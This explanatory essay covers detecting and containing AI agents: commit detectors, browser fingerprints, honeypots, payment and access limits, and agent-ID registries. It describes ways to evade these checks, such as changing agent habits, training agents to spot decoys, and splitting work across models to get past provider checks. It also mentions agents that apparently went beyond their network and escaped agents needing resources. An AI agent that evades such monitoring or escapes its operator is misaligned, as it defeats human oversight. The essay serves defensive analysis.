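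Real projects don't have equal numbers of agent and human commits (individual saved changes). For *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7.8 million commits and removed the agents' signatures. Agents had written 5.9% of the commits in the main test. Given a random agent commit and a random human one, a detector rated the agent commit as more likely to be agent-written up to 86% of the time. But when it had to decide which commits to flag as agent-written, at most 33% of its flags were correct.

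In a million commits, 59,000 would be labelled as the work of agents. The detector with the highest precision would flag about 88,000 commits, but only 29,000 of them would have that label, and it would miss about half of the commits that do. The other 59,000 flagged commits would be labelled human. Some of these may be by agents, because any commit without a recognised AI signature was labelled human, and people can turn those signatures off.

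The detectors also went out of date. The best detector did little better than chance on Claude Code when its training included no examples from that agent. Another detector's score for GitHub Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of Copilot's commits contained a standard template.

Much of the evidence was the length of the messages. In a typical project, Claude Code's messages had a median of 73 words and people's had 10. An operator who wanted to hide the agent could ask it to write shorter messages. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help choose which commits to review but can't replace a record made when the agent does the work.

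### Fingerprints of browsing agents

Agents that use web pages can leave clearer traces. *FP-Agent* recorded how seven browsing agents and 56 students typed, scrolled and moved the mouse on a test website. Its software told them apart almost perfectly from this behaviour, with an F1 of 0.999. It reached 0.82 using only technical details of the browser, such as fonts and screen size. Cloudflare's bot detection recognised one of the seven agents.

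The students held keys down longer and typed less evenly, while several agents pasted whole sentences or jumped straight to a button. But instructions can change these habits. Claude's browser agent normally filled in forms without keystrokes but typed when the prompt asked it to. Its keystrokes were still less than a millisecond apart, which would identify it as an agent, though its maker could presumably add delays. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) considers timing patterns unreliable because they are easy to alter.

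Older detectors, which only decide between "human" and "bot", can miss agents. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) found that two such detectors mistook 39.1% and 34.5% of agent sessions for human ones. After they added a separate category for agents, their detectors caught every agent, even when the agents replayed recordings of real people's mouse movements.

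The evidence came from Playwright, the program that controlled the browser, because it doesn't produce all the signals a physical mouse does. An agent that worked the mouse through the operating system might not leave this trace. The test may also have been too easy, because the people were solving puzzles that websites use to block bots, while the agents were doing other tasks.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) identified six web agents with 100% accuracy in a controlled setting by combining behaviour with details of the network connection. After only three requests, however, the F1 score was just over 60%, so a shop that has to decide quickly whether to accept an order would often get it wrong.

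A good fingerprint could make up for much of what is lost when agents visiting a web page carry no mark. With the mixed traffic in the last row of the table, a detector that flags 95% of unmarked agent requests and 1% of human ones would flag 66,525 requests, including 10,000 from humans. Of the flagged requests, 14.3% would be malicious, compared with 0.9% without the detector. If attackers disguised their agents well enough that it flagged only 10% of malicious requests, that share would fall to 1.7%, and most of the flagged requests would come from honest agents that hadn't tried to hide.

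An internet provider could also look for agents in encrypted traffic. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used the size and timing of the data exchanged between agents and their users to identify 50 agents with an F1 of 0.866. But the method requires observing the connection between the user and the agent, which a website under attack can't do.

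This way of finding unmarked agents is also intrusive. Zhang and colleagues guessed a person's type of occupation from the list of agents that person used. For 49 real participants, the right category was among the top three guesses 69% of the time. A government that asked internet providers to look for unmarked agents this way would learn a great deal about people who had done nothing wrong.

### Decoys

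A decoy, which security staff call a honeypot, is a fake server, file or password that no honest user has a reason to touch. Decoys get almost no legitimate traffic, so attackers have much less to hide among than they do on shared channels. A decoy can be as simple as a fake administrator password that raises an alarm when someone tries it.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a honeypot, or decoy system, designed to recognise AI agents. It presented visitors with hidden instructions that a language model might follow but a person or simple script would not, and measured how quickly they replied. An early trial recorded 800,000 hacking attempts and six possible agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that by early 2026 the honeypot had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts, with 14 possible agents and three confirmed by both methods. These numbers are weak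 evidence of how common attacking agents are now, because the honeypot attracted mostly routine scanning and could recognise only fully autonomous agents.

*Say Shibboleth* (2026) explains that hidden instructions are becoming less useful as developers train models to ignore them. Attackers can also teach their agents to look for decoys. One hacking agent recognised common decoys 97% of the time when its prompt listed the clues, and 19% when it didn't.

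More convincing decoys may help. *Honeyval* (2026) tested fake web applications that used a language model to write their replies. These decoys kept most attacking agents busy for longer than a decoy with fixed rules did, and on average they cost less to run than the attacks. Decoys can also fool people. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study of 120 professional security testers, all of whom interacted with decoys on a network, even when the researchers had warned them that decoys existed.

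An alarm can make a large difference if the agent has to try many times. If each attempt has a chance *s* of succeeding and a chance *d* of raising an alarm that ends the attack, the agent eventually gets in with probability

*s* / (*s* + *d*).

When both are 1%, the agent succeeds half the time. If decoys raise *d* to 9%, it succeeds one time in ten. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) similarly concludes, from simplified models of layered defences, that small improvements may offset an exponential rise in the number of independent attackers. In practice, the attacker may return from another address, so the defender has to use the warning to fix the weakness.

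Decoys can also catch agents that were never meant to attack anyone. A company can put a fake password or model file where its own agents have no reason to go. If OpenAI had done this inside its network, its agents might have set off an alarm before they reached Hugging Face. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys near things an escaped agent would need in order to keep running, such as cloud accounts and cryptocurrency wallets.

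A decoy reveals an attack but usually not the attacker's name. *Say Shibboleth* describes BlackSea, a system that plants files which run code on the machine the attacker is using and collect evidence from it. A company that did this without legal authority might break anti-hacking laws, and the machine could belong to another victim.

### Limits on the action itself

The transfer caps and confirmations Loosemore recommends work whether a person or an agent is clicking, but how well they work depends on the details.

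A spending cap of $500 a day per account limits what a hijacked agent can take, but an attacker who controls agents on 1,000 accounts could still take $500,000 a day. The bank therefore also needs to cap the total a new recipient can collect from all its customers.

Larger payments can require fresh approval from the customer, but the request must arrive through a channel the agent doesn't control. An agent operating the customer's browser can click "confirm" there itself. A message to a separate phone is safer, unless the agent can read that too. The message should state the amount and the recipient, and the approval should be valid only for that payment. Otherwise a hijacked agent could get approval to send $20 to a florist and use it to send $2,000 to a thief.

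People soon approve everything if an app asks too often, so the bank should save these requests for unusual or irreversible actions. For other payments, it can send a receipt and hold the money for a few hours so the customer can cancel.

Nobody can undo the theft of medical records, so a hospital needs to limit how quickly each account can open them. If the limit is 200 records an hour, copying a million records through one account would take about 208 days. An attacker with 100 accounts would need only 50 hours, but the hospital's staff should notice 100 accounts all working at the limit.

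These limits fail if the attacker finds a flaw that bypasses them. A separate system should therefore enforce the most important ones, so that breaking into the bank's website doesn't also let the attacker raise the spending cap.

### Checks by the companies attackers use

Attackers may need a model, servers and a way to collect money, and the companies that sell these services can check their customers. A model provider can ask who is behind an account, look for signs of hacking and close the account. A cloud host can do the same for people who rent servers, though it may see only that a program is running, not what it is for.

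Splitting the work between models makes such checks less effective. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus together produced malicious code 43% of the time, compared with 3% when the models worked separately. In one real campaign, attackers used the open model DeepSeek for reconnaissance and Claude for the harder steps.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, where model providers, cloud hosts and similar companies would combine their warnings. This could help the companies link accounts that look harmless separately. They would have to be willing to share information about paying customers, and privacy law may limit how much they can share.

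Payment companies can check who receives money. This could work even against a criminal who runs an open-weight model at home, because stolen card details are worth little until someone turns them into cash or goods. Cryptocurrency weakens the check, although an exchange that converts it into ordinary money can ask for the customer's name. The check may not catch a spy who wants documents rather than money.

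| Measure | Criminal with their own hardware | State |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing unmarked agents on an API | Works unless the criminal obtains a mark or finds another way in | The same, but a state has more means to steal a mark |
| Fingerprints | Work until the criminal changes the agent's habits | Probably weak, because a state can test its agents against detectors |
| Decoys | Work if the agent touches one | The same, though a patient team may recognise more of them |
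| Limits on the action | Reduce the damage | The same, unless the state finds a flaw that bypasses them |
| Checks by model providers | No effect if the criminal uses only their own model | No effect if the state uses only its own model |
| Checks by cloud hosts | Help only if the criminal also rents servers | The same, and a state can use front companies |
| Payment checks | Often useful against theft | Little use against spying |

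For a service with a small budget, limits on actions and a few false passwords are probably the best place to start. They work even if the attacker doesn't use a paid provider and ignores every marking law. Refusing unmarked agents on an API can then reduce the number of attacks that reach these defences.

### Who decides which agents get in

If major services refuse unmarked agents, the companies that issue and check marks will gain much control over the web. A shop could cite security to keep out a competitor's agent. A student with a homemade agent might never reach the minimum traffic that Cloudflare requires for registration.

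The proposal for critical infrastructure could add to this control. Mittelsteadt and colleagues see it as an advantage that demand from banks and hospitals would pressure neighbouring industries to adopt IDs. A rule written for insurance claims could therefore spread to ordinary shops and websites without any legislature deciding that it should.

Supporters can reply that marks don't have to come from a gatekeeper. With Web Bot Auth, anyone who has a web domain can publish a key and start signing requests. This is almost free, which helps students but also criminals, so services will want to know more before they trust an unfamiliar key.

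A fee of $20 per key would be small for a student who needs one, but an attacker who wants 10,000 new identities would pay $200,000. The fee wouldn't stop a criminal who needs only one good identity, since Fox Tempest's customers paid thousands of dollars for signed malware. New keys could also start with low limits that rise after months of normal use. A student could then begin at once, but a patient attacker could wait for the limits to rise.

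Websites already block visitors because of their IP address or because a detector flags them as probable bots. A student whose agent is blocked by mistake may have no way to prove who runs it. A signature could prove this, but it would help only if the website accepts keys from people it doesn't know, not just from a list of large companies.

Where the law requires marks, it can also require services to accept them. A registry should admit any operator that meets published conditions, with no minimum traffic, and should give reasons for refusing anyone. Operators should be able to appeal to someone who doesn't compete with them. Several registries would also help, if every service had to recognise all of them. The guaranteed platform access in Senator Warner's bill would be a related protection.

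These safeguards cost money and will sometimes fail, so lawmakers should also limit where services may demand a mark. A student's agent could then read a train timetable and buy a ticket within a low spending cap without a mark, and would need an ID only for something like submitting insurance claims.
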